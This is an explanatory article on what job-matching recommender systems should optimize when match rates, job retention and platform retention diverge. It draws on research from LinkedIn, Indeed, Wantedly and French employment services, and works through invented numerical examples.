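# What a job-matching recommender should optimize when match rates and retention diverge

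## What a job-matching recommender does, and what it can be scored on

A job-matching recommender is software that ranks vacancies for job seekers, or candidates for recruiters. Job boards such as Indeed, professional networks such as LinkedIn and public employment services such as France Travail use them. *Job Recommender Systems* (de Ruijt and Bhulai, 2021), a review of ten years of research, describes a pre-web forerunner on Minitel, the French terminal that worked over the telephone line. Job seekers sent in a résumé or a query, and the service compared its words with a fixed dictionary of occupations and returned vacancies that might suit them.

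Most current systems learn how to compare job seekers with vacancies from records of what people did. The software scores each pair of a job seeker and a vacancy, then shows the job seeker the few vacancies with the highest scores. Engineers choose a recorded event to count as success and adjust the model until pairs where the event happened score higher than pairs where it didn't, so their choice determines which vacancies people see. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a LinkedIn model that learns from applications, with each pair labelled 1 if the member applied to the job and 0 otherwise. The same method could use a click, a hire, or a worker still being in the job after twelve months, provided that event was recorded.

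### From a recommendation to a lasting job

When a recommender shows a job seeker a vacancy, the platform logs the showing at once and any click within seconds or minutes. An application may follow the same day, because job seekers favor new postings. Davis and Samaniego de la Parra (2024), in *Application Flows*, studied 125 million applications made from 2012 to 2017 on Dice.com, a US board for technical jobs. They found that 45 percent of applications went to vacancies less than 48 hours old. The median posting stayed up for only seven days.

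A job platform may not know whether someone applied if the application form is on another site. Some employers on Dice took applications through the site, but others sent job seekers to an outside page, and Dice recorded only that they had clicked through. About a quarter of the "applications" in the data are these click-throughs.

The employer then screens résumés, interviews, chooses someone, makes an offer and waits for an answer. This stage is slow, and most of it happens out of the platform's view. Dice postings lasted 9.4 days on average, while comparable vacancies in a US government survey stayed open more than four times as long, which leaves roughly a month for selection. The employer knows how each step went, the applicant knows some of it, and the platform can record what the employer does on its site. For example, *Distilling Long-Tail User Behavior into Scalable Embeddings for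 Job Search* (Ma, Lopes and colleagues, 2026), a post on Indeed's engineering blog, lists employer responses among the signals Indeed can learn from.

A job platform often has to infer that a hire has happened. Ask The Headhunter, a newsletter critical of job boards, reports that LinkedIn counts a "Confirmed Hire" when someone applies through the site and later updates their profile to show the new employer. The newsletter objects that this records a profile change, not a hire. People may take months to update a profile, so LinkedIn also uses a model's estimate, the "predicted confirmed hire", as a stand-in; *Online Experimentation with Surrogate Metrics* (2021) presents a case study of it. Public employment services have better but still incomplete records. At France Travail, caseworkers record hires, and Bied, Caillou and colleagues filled some of the gaps for *A Job I Like or a Job I Can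 Get* (2026) using a national register in which employers declare new hires.

The platform can't know whether a worker stayed in a job for a year until a year after the worker starts, which is about thirteen months after the recommendation. Even then, the information is in the employer's payroll records, and the platform gets it only if the worker keeps a profile up to date or somebody asks.

Few recommendations lead to clicks, fewer lead to applications, and very few lead to hires. Bied and colleagues ran two field tests in which each job seeker saw ten recommended vacancies. In the 2022 test, a ranking based on job seekers' stated search criteria produced about 42 clicks and 4 or 5 applications per 1,000 recommendations. In the 2023 test, the same kind of ranking produced 0.42 hires per 1,000, or about one hire for every 2,400 recommendations. Across all five rankings in the 2022 test,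 job seekers saw 189,470 recommendations, and the researchers recorded three hires.

The choice of event partly determines how much data there will be. Ma and colleagues call a user's application history "strong but sparse" and the history of clicks and impressions weaker but dense. Liu and colleagues report that applications at LinkedIn are 16 times rarer than skips or clicks. They still train on applications because, they argue, people weigh their qualifications and career plans before applying, whereas a click may show only passing interest. Bied and colleagues list the targets of about a dozen existing systems, including those of LinkedIn, Indeed, CareerBuilder and several European employment services. The targets are clicks, saves, applications, hires and measures of fit, and none is an event after the hire.

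### One side or both

A one-sided recommender predicts only how the person looking at the list will respond, such as whether a job seeker will click on a vacancy or apply to it. De Ruijt and Bhulai found that most of the 87 studies they reviewed took this approach, and that few addressed the possible harm to employers, who have to review and reject applicants the system sends them.

A hire takes two decisions, however. Recruiting Headlines, in *Indeed Reports Increase to 31 Hires Per Minute Following AI Integration* (2026), quotes the head of Indeed's parent company, Hisayuki Idekoba, to the effect that job seeker and employer both "have to say 'yes'". A two-sided recommender, which researchers also call reciprocal, estimates both decisions. Ute, Ichimura and Saito (2026), in *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable*, describe one on Wantedly Visit, a job-matching service where recruiters look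 through recommended candidates and may send some of them a "scout", a message about a specific opening. The system estimates

P(match) = P(recruiter sends a scout) × P(candidate replies, given a scout).

Multiplying the two probabilities can reverse a ranking. Suppose recruiters would write to candidate X 20 percent of the time and X replies to 5 percent of such messages, while recruiters would write to Y 5 percent of the time and Y replies to 40 percent. A system that predicts only scouts scores X four times as high as Y, but Y is twice as likely to match, at 2 percent versus 1 percent.

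"Match" on Wantedly thus means a scout and a reply, while elsewhere it may mean an application or a hire. The match rate is the number of matches divided by the number of recommendations shown, so a 2 percent rate on one platform is hard to compare with a 2 percent rate on another without knowing which event each platform counts. Indeed's headline figure of 31 hires a minute, or about 16 million a year, doesn't include how long any of those hires lasted.

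### Two things called retention

People in the field use "retention" for two things. Job retention is whether a hired worker is still in the job after a stated time. Platform retention is whether a job seeker or employer keeps using the platform, and its opposite is churn.

For a single job seeker, job retention and retention on the site can move in opposite directions. Someone who finds a good job in March, stops looking and never logs in again raises both job retention and churn. Someone whose new job ends in May and who returns to the site in June lowers both. In an experiment that ran for about four weeks in late 2025, Ute and colleagues counted users as churned if they had logged in during the four weeks before the test but not during it. This definition doesn't distinguish people who left because a match turned into a job from people who gave up.

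(For employers the two meanings sit closer together, at least some of the time. A firm whose hires stay has a reason to come back with its next vacancy. It also has fewer vacancies to fill.)

This distinction matters because two people who both choose retention over matches may want different things. One may want the ranking to account for how long jobs last, while the other wants more scouts to reach users who are about to drop out. An experiment that reduces churn doesn't support the first plan, nor does a study of how long hires stay support the second.

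### Proxies, and what they stand in for

A proxy is a quantity that a platform optimizes or measures in place of its target outcome, the result that matters but arrives late or is hard to measure. Companies often call the target outcome their "north star". Clicks can be a proxy for applications, applications for hires, and hires for people in good jobs, so the same number may be one team's target and another team's proxy.

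Platforms use proxies because they have to make decisions before they can observe the outcome they care about. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts, most of them from online platforms. Typical experiments at these companies last between three days and three months. All the participants agreed that their companies care most about longer-term business results, but can't feasibly run experiments long enough to observe them directly. Measuring one-year job retention would take much longer than a typical experiment.

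Waiting doesn't always help, either. *The Noise Is the Signal* (2026) examines past experiments at one company whose north star was profit during the experiment and the four weeks after it. Only about a tenth of the variation in measured effects on that metric across experiments reflected real differences between the changes tested; the rest was noise. For the typical candidate proxy, about three quarters of the variation reflected real differences. The paper gives a reason to expect a similar problem at other companies, though it doesn't claim that every north star is this noisy. Companies choose north stars because they are slow and consequential, and short experiments measure slow things badly.

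Relying on a proxy is risky because when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Optimizing the proxy favors whatever raises it most easily, even if the target outcome does not improve.

*Decision Traces* (2026) shows such a gap in hiring by linking one employer's recruitment records to what its new agents did afterwards. Between 2022 and 2025, yearly hires rose from 1,486 to 3,623, while the share of hires who became productive fell from 41.5 to 21.1 percent. If those shares hold for everyone hired in each year, the number of productive agents rose from roughly 620 to 760. A team scored on hires would report growth of 144 percent, while one scored on productive agents would report about 24 percent. The paper cannot separate the possible causes, so this isn't a clean case of Goodhart's law. The employer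 was reaching deeper into the pool of applicants, the market may have changed, and the software that scored candidates may have selected for speed.

All of this describes the hire from the employer's side. Describing it from the worker's side requires one more term, surplus, which is how much better a job is for the worker than continuing to search, counting pay, hours, commute and everything else the worker cares about. A job can last a long time and have almost no surplus. The formal definition comes with the case for the job seeker's welfare.

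### Three vacancies

An invented example shows how much the measures can differ. Suppose the recommender shows each of three vacancies 1,000 times. The hiring rates are far above the French ones, only to keep the numbers readable.

Vacancy A fills quickly, but people soon leave. Vacancy B leads to fewer than half as many hires, but the job is much better than what those workers would otherwise have found, and most stay. Vacancy C leads to as many hires as B, and nearly everyone stays because no other employer is in reach, though the job is barely better than continuing to search.

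Working out the first-year surplus takes an assumption about when people quit. The simplest is a constant quitting rate, under which a worker is as likely to leave in one month as in any other, given that they have stayed until then. If a share *s* of hires is still there after twelve months, the average hire works

12 × (1 − *s*) / (−ln *s*)

months of the first year. For vacancy A, with *s* = 0.25, that is 12 × 0.75 / 1.386, or about 6.5 months. Twenty hires, each working 6.5 months at a surplus of 100 a month, make 13,000.

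| Per 1,000 recommendations | Vacancy A | Vacancy B | Vacancy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hires | 20 | 9 | 9 |
| Share still in the job after a year | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Surplus per month in the job | 100 | 300 | 20 |
| Workers still in the job after a year | 5 | 6.3 | 8.1 |
| Average months worked in the first year | 6.5 | 10.1 | 11.4 |
| Total first-year surplus | about 13,000 | about 27,300 | about 2,050 |

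Each measure ranks a different vacancy first. A system that learns from hires will show people vacancy A, which has 20 hires against 9 each for B and C. One that learns from job retention will show them C, which has 8.1 workers still employed, against 6.3 for B and 5 for A. B has by far the largest first-year surplus. A's quick turnover only partly explains why it falls behind B, because even if all 20 of its hires stayed the full year, its total would be 24,000, still less than B's.

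A might well score highest on platform retention too. Fifteen of its twenty hires left within the year, and if they return to the site to look for work, they count as returning users. B would add about three returning users this way, and C about one.

The table stops at twelve months and doesn't count what happens to people after they leave. If A's fifteen leavers moved on to something better because of what they had learned there, 13,000 is too low. The table also leaves out the employers and the applicants who were turned down.

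There are five main answers to what a recommender should optimize. The first is to maximize applications and hires, which platforms can count soonest and in the largest numbers. The second is to keep users on the platform by steering matches toward the job seekers and employers most likely to leave. The third is to favor jobs that last, ranking vacancies by the chance that a hire will still be there after a stated time. Bied and colleagues propose the fourth, the job seeker's welfare, which means ranking vacancies by the surplus a worker can expect from seeing them. The fifth is to optimize for the whole job market by scoring all the recommendations together, including their effects on employers and other job seekers, such as congestion, where too many applicants apply for the same vacancies.

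## The case for maximizing applications and hires

Commercial job platforms mostly train their recommenders on clicks and applications, while public employment services more often use hires. The table follows a list that Bied and colleagues compiled in March 2026. For the employment services, it covers only systems that economists tested with them.

| Platform or service | What it recommends | What its system learns from |
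|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Vacancies | Applications, saves |
| Indeed | Vacancies | Clicks, applications |
| CareerBuilder | Vacancies | Applications |
| Xing (2017 research challenge) | Vacancies | Impressions, clicks |
| Swedish employment service | Vacancies | Clicks |
| Danish employment service | Occupations | Hires |
| Dutch employment service | Occupations | Hires |
| French employment service | Firms | Hires |
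| Swiss employment service | Occupations | Fit with a skills profile |

The Danish, Dutch and French systems learn from hires, but they recommend occupations or firms, not single vacancies. A large occupation produces many hires to learn from. LinkedIn and Indeed rank individual vacancies, each of which usually produces one hire at most, so hires are much harder for them to use.

### What LinkedIn trains on and measures

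LinkedIn has used hires for part of its recommendations. *Learning to Retrieve for Job Matching* (Shen, Juan et al., 2024) describes a system that treated promoted jobs, for which employers pay by the click, separately from free listings. To send qualified applicants to employers with promoted jobs, LinkedIn's engineers went through confirmed hires and noted which attributes of a member went with which attributes of a job, such as a machine-learning engineer moving into a language-processing role. They dropped any combination that appeared fewer than three times or had more failures than hires, which cut the list from 25 million combinations to 5 million. For free listings, they trained on clicks and applications because the goal was to keep job seekers engaged.

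Neither system's online tests measured hires. The hire-based system used about 15 percent more of employers' advertising budgets while engagement stayed flat, and LinkedIn adopted it. In job search, the engagement-based system raised applications by 1.45 percent and the click rate by 1.49 percent.

Liu and colleagues' 2025 system learns from applications and works in two stages. First, a language model converts each job posting, profile and résumé into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A second model then uses a graph of 763 million members, jobs, skills, companies and other items, joined by 12.3 billion links such as "applied to" or "has this skill". It adjusts each item's numbers using those of its neighbors, which helps with members who have done little on the site. LinkedIn's ranking models use the adjusted numbers as an input.

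The team gave the new system to half of LinkedIn's members and compared them with the other half. Applications rose by 1.5 percent, dismissed jobs per application fell by 3.2 percent, and successful job search sessions rose by 1.0 percent. A session counts as successful if the user applies for a job, saves one or sets up a job alert. This measure does not depend on whether an application has any chance of succeeding, and it counts a session as unsuccessful when the user reads ten postings and sensibly decides against all of them.

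LinkedIn has since added a measure that doesn't depend on what users do. *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (Borisyuk, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that follows a written company policy to grade how well a job fits a search, from 0 to 4. The ranking model learns to reproduce those grades and to predict clicks, applications and other reactions. *Leveraging LLM generated labels to reduce bad matches in job recommendations* (2024) gives a reason for using such grades: people mostly pursue what interests them, so passing over a job is poor evidence that it was a bad match.

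Compared with LinkedIn's older ranking system, the new search cut the share of poor matches among the top ten results by 47 percent. An earlier four-week test of a new way of interpreting searches, in *Powering Job Search at Scale* (2025), also used graded relevance and poor matches as its yardsticks. These grades can catch an irrelevant result that attracts clicks. They don't measure whether the employer would hire the person searching. (A later auction stage, which *Scaling Up Efficient Small Language Models Serving and Deployment* (2025) describes, also brings in business objectives.)

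### Indeed's choice between model fit and apply rate

Engineers can judge a new model by how well it predicts or by what users do once it is live. Teams at Indeed disagreed about which should decide a launch. Indeed's *Normalized Entropy or Apply Rate*, a post on the company's engineering blog, works through the question. Normalized entropy is a measure of fit:

normalized entropy = average log loss of the model / log loss from predicting the overall average for everyone

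Log loss is high when a model gives a low probability to something that happens, or a high probability to something that doesn't. A normalized entropy below 1 means the model predicts better than using the average as every prediction would.

The post recommends using product metrics such as applications to decide which models to launch, with normalized entropy as a guardrail so that no launch makes predictions worse. More accurate predictions may not change what anyone sees. If all of a model's predictions are twice as high as they should be, halving them improves normalized entropy but leaves every vacancy in the same place on the list. Indeed's rankings also combine the predictions of several models, so an improvement in one can have no effect on the final order.

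The combined score can also miss the goal. In emails inviting people to apply, Indeed once ranked jobs by the expected number of positive responses to applications, but the product team's goal was hires. The post describing this contains no test results, but its reasoning supports judging a recommender by what users and employers do.

### Why count applications and hires at all

The best argument for early events is that they provide more data to train on. A month of LinkedIn activity gave Shen and colleagues 135 million clicks and 12 million applications, while a month of confirmed hires gave them 457,000 records.

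Scarcity also makes tests expensive. For an event that follows a share *p* of recommendations, a common rule of thumb for the number of recommendations needed in each half of a test is

16 × (1 − *p*) / (*p* × *r*²)

where *r* is the relative change the test should have a good chance of detecting. At the rates from the French field tests, detecting a 10 percent improvement takes about 36,000 recommendations per half for clicks, 350,000 for applications and 3.8 million for hires. If half of all hires last a year, detecting the same improvement in one-year job retention takes about 7.6 million, plus a wait of thirteen months. (Real tests need more than this, because ten recommendations to one person are not ten independent trials.)

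Quick feedback matters for training a recommender as well as for testing it. The median posting on Dice stayed up for a week, so a recommender trained on labels that take a year to collect learns about vacancies that closed long ago. It can still learn which kinds of job last, if those kinds don't change much.

A second argument is that long unemployment is costly. Suppose a worker can start at 2,000 a month now, or go three more months without income and then start at 2,200. The worker who waits needs 33 months from today to catch up in total earnings. Unemployment benefits shorten that period, and any loss of skills during the search lengthens it. On these numbers, a platform that gets people hired quickly helps them, even if the jobs are slightly worse. But this calculation depends on the first job lasting, which a count of hires doesn't measure.

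Defenders also point out that platforms have little control over what happens after a hire. People leave because of a bad manager, a sick parent or a round of layoffs. A ranking team judged on one-year retention will spend much of its time explaining departures its software didn't cause. This is a good reason not to judge a team on raw retention, but a weaker reason to ignore retention altogether, since some employers lose people much faster than others and a recommender can learn which ones.

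The last argument is that a single count is easy to check. When a platform blends several goals, someone has to choose the weights, and outsiders can't easily tell how that choice affected the results. Borisyuk and colleagues trained one model to predict five reactions, giving clicks and applications a weight of 0.4 each, dismissals 0.1, and shortlisting and a "bad fit" signal 0.05 each. Compared with equal weights, this improved predictions of clicks and applications but worsened predictions of dismissals and bad fit. The weights may have been sensible, but a team that reports only a blended score can hide a loss on one goal behind a gain on another, which is harder to do when reporting the number of applications.

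### How clicks mislead

The usual complaint about clicks is that they favor well-known employers. According to this argument, job seekers see a title and a company name before they click, and they click more often on names they recognize. A recommender trained on these clicks ranks those employers higher. More people then see them, so the next round of training data contains even more clicks on them.

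Good evidence indicates that an employer's reputation affects job seekers. *Employer Reputation and the Labor Market* (2023) uses the fact that Glassdoor, a site where workers review employers, rounds its ratings for display. Two employers with almost identical ratings can show different scores because they fall on either side of a rounding threshold. The displayed rating affected employers' ability to attract workers on Dice. The effects were strongest for smaller and less established firms, which suggests that an online rating partly substitutes for the reputation that well-known firms already have.

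The evidence for the feedback loop comes from recommenders in general. *Evolution of Popularity Bias* (2022) identifies three contributing factors: some items start with larger audiences, models tend to rank items with more past clicks above others that users like equally, and each new model trains on clicks that earlier models helped produce. Nothing suggests that job sites are an exception, but the claim that click-trained job recommenders favor famous employers remains an inference.

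De Ruijt and Bhulai relay a finding from LinkedIn that job seekers do apply to less popular but relevant vacancies when these appear at the top of the list. This shows why the loop would matter, since a vacancy may have few clicks only because it was placed low on the list.

### How applications mislead

An application takes more effort than a click, but it still shows only the job seeker's interest. Ranking vacancies by applications has the same flaw as ranking candidates on Wantedly by scouts alone. A vacancy can rank first because many people apply, even if the employer rejects nearly all of them.

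In Indeed's records, application rates are a poor guide to success rates. *Model Threshold Optimization for Segmented Job-Jobseeker Recommendation System* (Jin, Alampally and colleagues, 2022) compares how often people started an application with how often an application led to a positive response from the employer. Several occupations, mostly blue-collar, had low application rates but reasonable success per application, while some others, mostly white-collar, had the opposite pattern. Jin and colleagues warn against comparing occupations directly, because the nature of the work affects both rates.

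*Pseudo-online Measurement of Retrieval Recall for Job Recommendations* (Wu, Pang and Cai, 2024) reports a similar gap in an Indeed experiment that changed part of the recommender itself, one of the systems that find jobs for recommendation emails. Applications rose 2.06 percent. Positive contacts between job seekers and employers fell 0.6 percent and outcomes such as interviews rose 0.59 percent, but neither change was statistically significant. These events are rarer than applications, so their measurements are noisier, and the test can't rule out that interviews rose as much as applications did. A team that looked only at applications would still have reported a clear win without knowing whether interviews had increased.

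Applications can also rise when the jobs on offer haven't changed. In an experiment in *The More you Know*, a job site showed people how many others had started an application for a posting. This made them 2 to 5 percent more likely to start or finish one themselves, a larger effect than the 1.5 percent that LinkedIn's new system achieved. More worryingly, Indeed's post suggests that people may apply to more jobs because their earlier applications were unsuccessful. Fortune (2025) reports that employers not responding was the biggest complaint in a survey of job seekers, and that Indeed made employer responsiveness a priority as a result.

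Applications contain some information about the chance of success. Bied and colleagues found that job seekers were less likely to apply when their estimated chance of getting the job was lower, so people already screen out some jobs they have little chance of getting. Some changes that bring in more applications also bring in better ones. In an experiment with a technology firm, Pinger and Thon (2025, *How to Attract Talent*) found that job advertisements stressing career advancement attracted more well-qualified applicants, and the firm invited more people to interview.

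### How hires mislead

The objection to maximizing hires is that it favors jobs with high turnover. If workers stay in a job for four months on average, the employer has to fill it nine times in three years, compared with once if they stay for all three. A platform that reports total hires gets credit for all nine.

This doesn't show that a recommender will *rank* the short-lived job higher. The employer advertises it nine times as often, so the platform may also show it nine times as often, and the number of hires per recommendation can stay the same. The recommender will favor the short-lived job only if something else raises that rate. Employers with high turnover may be less selective because they need people right away, so each application is more likely to lead to a hire. Frequent advertising may also raise the rate directly. De Ruijt and Bhulai quote LinkedIn engineers who noticed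 that an earlier system kept favoring new postings because users like to apply to them, and a job that the employer advertises again every four months looks new each time.

Only the appeal of new postings has direct evidence. The rest is argument, which could be tested by comparing turnover in the jobs that a system trained on hires recommends with turnover in the jobs it does not recommend.

### Moving the label further down the path

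Defenders of this approach have a natural reply. If applications ignore the employer's decision, train on interviews or hires instead. Indeed was already doing a version of this in 2022. Jin and colleagues describe three models in a chain, whose predictions the system multiplies to rank jobs:

P(positive outcome) = P(response) × P(application, given a response) × P(positive outcome, given an application)

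A response is any reaction by the job seeker, including "not interested", and a positive outcome is a result such as a follow-up conversation, an interview or an offer. The last factor lowers the score of a vacancy that attracts many applications but rarely leads to a positive outcome.

LinkedIn does something similar for paying members with Top Applicant Jobs, which is trained on whether employers contact applicants. In a twelve-week test of the 2025 system, positive employer responses rose by 2.4 percent and rejections fell by 5.5 percent. A recommender can therefore improve employer responses, and a platform can measure the improvement within a few months. Because the test introduced new inputs to the model, it's unclear how much of the gain came from the choice of label.

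Later labels also have defects. Platforms see only part of what employers do, and Indeed warns in its post that this can make the data biased as well as sparse. It also mentions "spammy" employers who contact candidates whether or not they fit. Jin and colleagues found that employer responses could take a few weeks to arrive, which was one reason they abandoned a method that would have continuously adjusted the live system. They eventually tuned the cutoff scores for three occupations and tested the result for two weeks. The application start rate rose significantly in all three, but the number of positive outcomes did so in only one.

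The 2023 French field test comes closest to a direct test of the reply, because it compared rankings trained on hires with one trained on applications. Hires were too rare to settle the matter, so Bied and colleagues estimated each recommendation's value to the job seeker, which here is roughly the chance of an application times the chance that it succeeds. By that estimate, both rankings trained only on hires did worse than the one trained on applications.

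One likely reason is a shortage of data, since there were 75,744 hires spread over more than half a million vacancies. Another is that hiring records give little information about whether a different person would apply for the same job if they saw it. However, the comparison somewhat favors the application-trained ranking, because the estimated chance of an application was based mainly on its scores.

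The best ranking in the test also learned from hires, but it took predicted applications and the job seeker's stated preferences as inputs. So the defenders are partly right. Hires make a better target than applications if the system also uses the more plentiful early signals to predict them. (When applications are rare, ranking by the true probability of a hire even comes close to ranking by the job seeker's welfare, for reasons that belong with the case for welfare.)

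Better predictions of hires don't reduce turnover, though. In the earlier example, a recommender that predicted hires perfectly would still rank vacancy A first, despite its quick turnover.

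## The case for keeping users on the platform

A recommender that maximizes matches counts every match equally, whoever gets it. Supporters of platform retention counter that one more match may persuade a user who has had none to stay, while a user who already has ten will stay anyway. If a platform ranks people only by their chance of a match, it keeps showing the same popular few. Many of the others leave, and the platform has fewer people to match next month.

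Records from two platforms fit this account. Ute and colleagues found that Wantedly Visit's old ranking directed recruiters mainly to users who were already likely to match. A match on Wantedly means that a user receives a scout and replies. Users with very few recent matches were much more likely to churn, while extra matches made little difference for those who had several. Kishimoto, Takehi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness*, found the same pattern on a large Japanese dating platform. They compared users' matches in February 2025 with whether they logged in again in March, and the first few matches were associated with the largest differences in return rates.

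In theory, the shrinking can continue until nobody is left. *Matching of Users and Creators in Two-Sided Markets with Departures* (2024) models a platform that recommends content creators to viewers, where anyone who gets too little from the platform leaves. In one example, two creators each get one viewer fewer than they need and quit. The remaining creators are too few to fill the viewers' recommendation lists, so all the viewers quit as well. The example shows only that such a collapse is possible, and doesn't establish how common it is.

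None of this shows that giving people more matches makes them stay. Someone who was never very interested may write a thin profile, ignore messages, get few matches and leave, and an extra match might not change that. Records of past behavior would look the same whether or not matches affect retention, so it takes an experiment to find out.

### How MRet decides who gets a match

Kishimoto and colleagues propose an algorithm called Matching for Retention (MRet), which ranks people by how much showing them would raise the chance that users on both sides stay. It requires an estimate of r(x, y), the chance that users x and y would match, and a retention curve for each user, f(x, m), which gives the chance that user x stays on the platform after m matches. MRet learns these curves from past records of users' profiles, their match counts and whether they stayed.

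When user x logs in, MRet looks for the list of people with the largest total gain:

gain = [f(x, m_x + expected matches from the list) − f(x, m_x)] + the sum, over each person y on the list, of [f(y, m_y + expected matches with x) − f(y, m_y)]

Everything before the sum is the gain for the person viewing the list, and the sum is the gain for the people listed.

A user's first match can be worth more than another user's tenth. In an invented example, an employer with two matches this month logs in, and the site can recommend only one candidate, Ana or Ben. A third match would raise the employer's chance of staying from 80 to 84 percent.

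| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Matches so far this month | 9 | 0 |
| Chance of a match with this employer | 40% | 20% |
| Candidate's chance of staying without the match | 95% | 50% |
| Candidate's chance of staying with the match | 95.5% | 70% |
| Expected gain for the candidate | 0.2 points | 4.0 points |
| Expected gain for the employer | 1.6 points | 0.8 points |
| Total expected gain | 1.8 points | 4.8 points |

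Each expected gain is the chance of a match times the change it would make to the chance of staying. A system that maximizes matches shows Ana, while MRet shows Ben, even though he is half as likely to match. The better choice also depends on the employer. If the employer had no matches yet, and the first would raise its chance of staying by 30 points, showing Ana would have the larger expected gain, at 12.2 points compared with 10 for Ben.

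When the list has only one place, MRet can calculate the gain for each candidate and pick the largest. Longer lists are harder because the employer's gain depends on everyone on the list. For example, a second strong candidate adds less if the first is almost certain to produce a match. There are about 990 trillion ways to choose and order five people out of 1,000. Kishimoto and colleagues report that the exact problem is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly.

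They get around this by assuming that retention curves are concave, so each extra match adds no more than the one before. For a concave curve, the value at an average is at least as high as the average of the values, a result called Jensen's inequality. This lets them split the employer's gain into a separate piece for each candidate, with a total that never overstates the true gain. Each candidate then gets a score:

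score(y) = f(x, m_x + A × r(x, y)) / A + f(y, m_y + r(x, y)) − f(y, m_y)

A is the total attention that the places on the list receive, counting the top place as 1. If the second place gets half as much attention as the top place, the third gets a third as much, and so on, A is about 2.3 for a list of five. MRet sorts candidates by this score.

Sorting finds the list with the best guaranteed minimum gain, which may not be the list with the largest gain. The difference seems small. In a simulation with 20 people on each side and lists of three, the researchers could check every possible list, and MRet's lists did almost exactly as well as the best ones.

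### What the simulations found

Kishimoto and colleagues first tested MRet on simulated users, with 1,000 on each side, five recommendations per login and 2,000 logins. MRet kept more users than any alternative but produced only about 70 percent as many matches as a ranking by match probability. That ranking produced far more matches than random lists but kept about the same share of users.

MRet also beat FairCo, a method that gives people exposure in proportion to their chance of matching. FairCo doesn't account for how many matches each person needs in order to stay, so it gives some people more exposure than they need and others too little.

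The researchers defined the invented users' retention curves themselves, making each one rise and then level off. An algorithm designed for such curves should do well on them, and the researchers say they expected the result.

The second test used data from the Japanese dating platform. The researchers took 1,000 men and 1,000 women with relatively many interactions and estimated the missing match probabilities. They then built retention curves from 60,000 records of other users and simulated 3,000 logins. MRet again kept the most users. The ranking by match probability came second, well ahead of FairCo and random lists, which wasted many of their recommendations on pairs that had no chance of matching, as most pairs did. With only 2,000 training records, MRet did at least as well as the ranking by match probability and much better than the other two methods. With 16,000, it came close to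 a version given the true curves.

The real data come from dating, not from a job platform, and no dating user saw a list that MRet produced. The simulation also assumes that a user who gets another match becomes as likely to stay as similar users who already had that many. If people get fewer matches because they are uninterested, the real gain would be smaller.

### The Wantedly experiment

Ute and colleagues tested the general idea on a live job platform, using a simpler method than MRet. (Yuta Saito is an author of both papers.) They kept Wantedly's ranking by match probability but raised the scores of users who had recently received fewer than three scouts:

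new score = old score + β × γⁿ

Here β sets the size of the boost, and *n* is how often the user already appears near the top of companies' lists. The decay factor γ shrinks the boost as the user becomes more visible. Users got no boost with companies where their original score was below a cutoff, since a match there was unlikely anyway. The researchers chose the limit of three scouts after a model trained on past logs showed that receiving few scouts was an early sign of churn.

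From November 10 to December 8, 2025, about 3,000 randomly chosen recruiters saw the boosted ranking and about 3,000 others saw the old one. The analysis covered users who had logged in during the previous 28 days and appeared in at least one of these recruiters' lists, about 20,400 for the boosted ranking and 20,900 for the old one.

| Outcome with the boost, compared with the old ranking | Estimate | p-value |
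|---|---|---|
| User churn, all users | odds ratio 0.957 | 0.128 |
| User churn, users shown to only one group of recruiters | odds ratio 0.948 | 0.223 |
| User churn, no scouts before the test | odds ratio 0.956 | 0.200 |
| User churn, 1–2 scouts before the test | odds ratio 0.948 | 0.359 |
| User churn, 3 or more scouts before the test | odds ratio 1.015 | 0.893 |
| Total matches | +5.4% | not significant |
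| Company churn | +0.006 | 0.77 |
| Company churn score from a model | −0.007 | 0.34 |

An odds ratio below 1 means less churn with the boost. If 20 percent of users would have churned under the old ranking, a ratio of 0.957 corresponds to 19.3 percent under the new one. The p-value of 0.128 means that if the boost did nothing, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 13 percent of the time. By a rough calculation from that figure, the data are consistent with anything from a 10 percent cut in the odds of churn to a 1 percent rise. Ute and colleagues acknowledge that the result is inconclusive.

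When users are grouped by how many scouts they had received earlier, the estimates follow the pattern the theory predicts, with less churn among those who had received few and no improvement among the rest. But none of the estimates is statistically significant, and the researchers do not treat the differences between groups as real.

One weakness is that the experiment randomized recruiters but measured churn among users, and many users appeared in front of both kinds of recruiter. The sample sizes imply that about 14,000 people, roughly 70 percent of each group, were also in the other group. This overlap tends to hide any effect, because most of the comparison group could benefit from the boost too. Restricting the analysis to users who appeared to only one group of recruiters avoids the problem, but it leaves only about 6,000 users with the boost and 6,600 without. (Experiments on two-sided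 platforms often have this trouble.)

The researchers also did not establish whether the boosted users received more scouts or matches. Without that evidence, even a clear result would not have shown that matches kept people on the site.

The company figures are only partly reassuring. They cover companies whose contracts ended during the test, and Wantedly's *FY2025 Financial Results* (2025) lists contracts of 6, 12 and 24 months. If contracts were yearly, only about one in thirteen would come up for renewal in four weeks. A company whose recruiters disliked the new lists might not leave until the following autumn.

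### When success counts as churn

If the boost had clearly reduced churn, Wantedly would know that more people were logging in, but not whether more of them were finding jobs, because its churn figure includes people who found a job and stopped looking.

Churn can make a better system look worse because it counts people who leave after finding jobs along with those who give up. Suppose 1,000 job seekers use one ranking, and 50 find jobs and leave while 150 give up, so churn is 20 percent. With another ranking, 90 find jobs and 130 give up. The second ranking serves job seekers better, but its churn is 22 percent, so a team judged on churn would reject it.

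In the Wantedly test, the distortion was probably small, since few people go from a first message to a new job within four weeks. It would matter more if a platform trained its recommender on logins for years.

An algorithm like MRet could even learn to withhold matches, because one good match may be enough for someone to leave a job site. Suppose users with four matches log in less often than users with three because more of them have been hired. The retention curve then falls at the fourth match, so MRet would count that match as a loss for the candidate and might show the employer someone else. This is mathematically possible because a concave curve can rise to a peak and then fall. It is unknown whether real curves on job platforms have this shape, but if they do, nothing in the method would prevent the problem.

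### Who pays, and for what

A platform could produce the same result deliberately if it earned money while users searched. Gieselmann (2025), in *(Mis-)Matchmaker*, models a monopoly platform that earns a fee or advertising revenue for every period a user stays active. Each period, the platform recommends one person, and both sides accept or reject. If the platform can charge each type of user the full value of a good match, it makes the best match immediately and collects that value in one payment. If it must charge everyone the same price or rely on advertising, it can earn more by recommending people it expects users to reject. Users then search longer, and some end up in worse matches. Gieselmann applies the argument to job platforms as well as dating.

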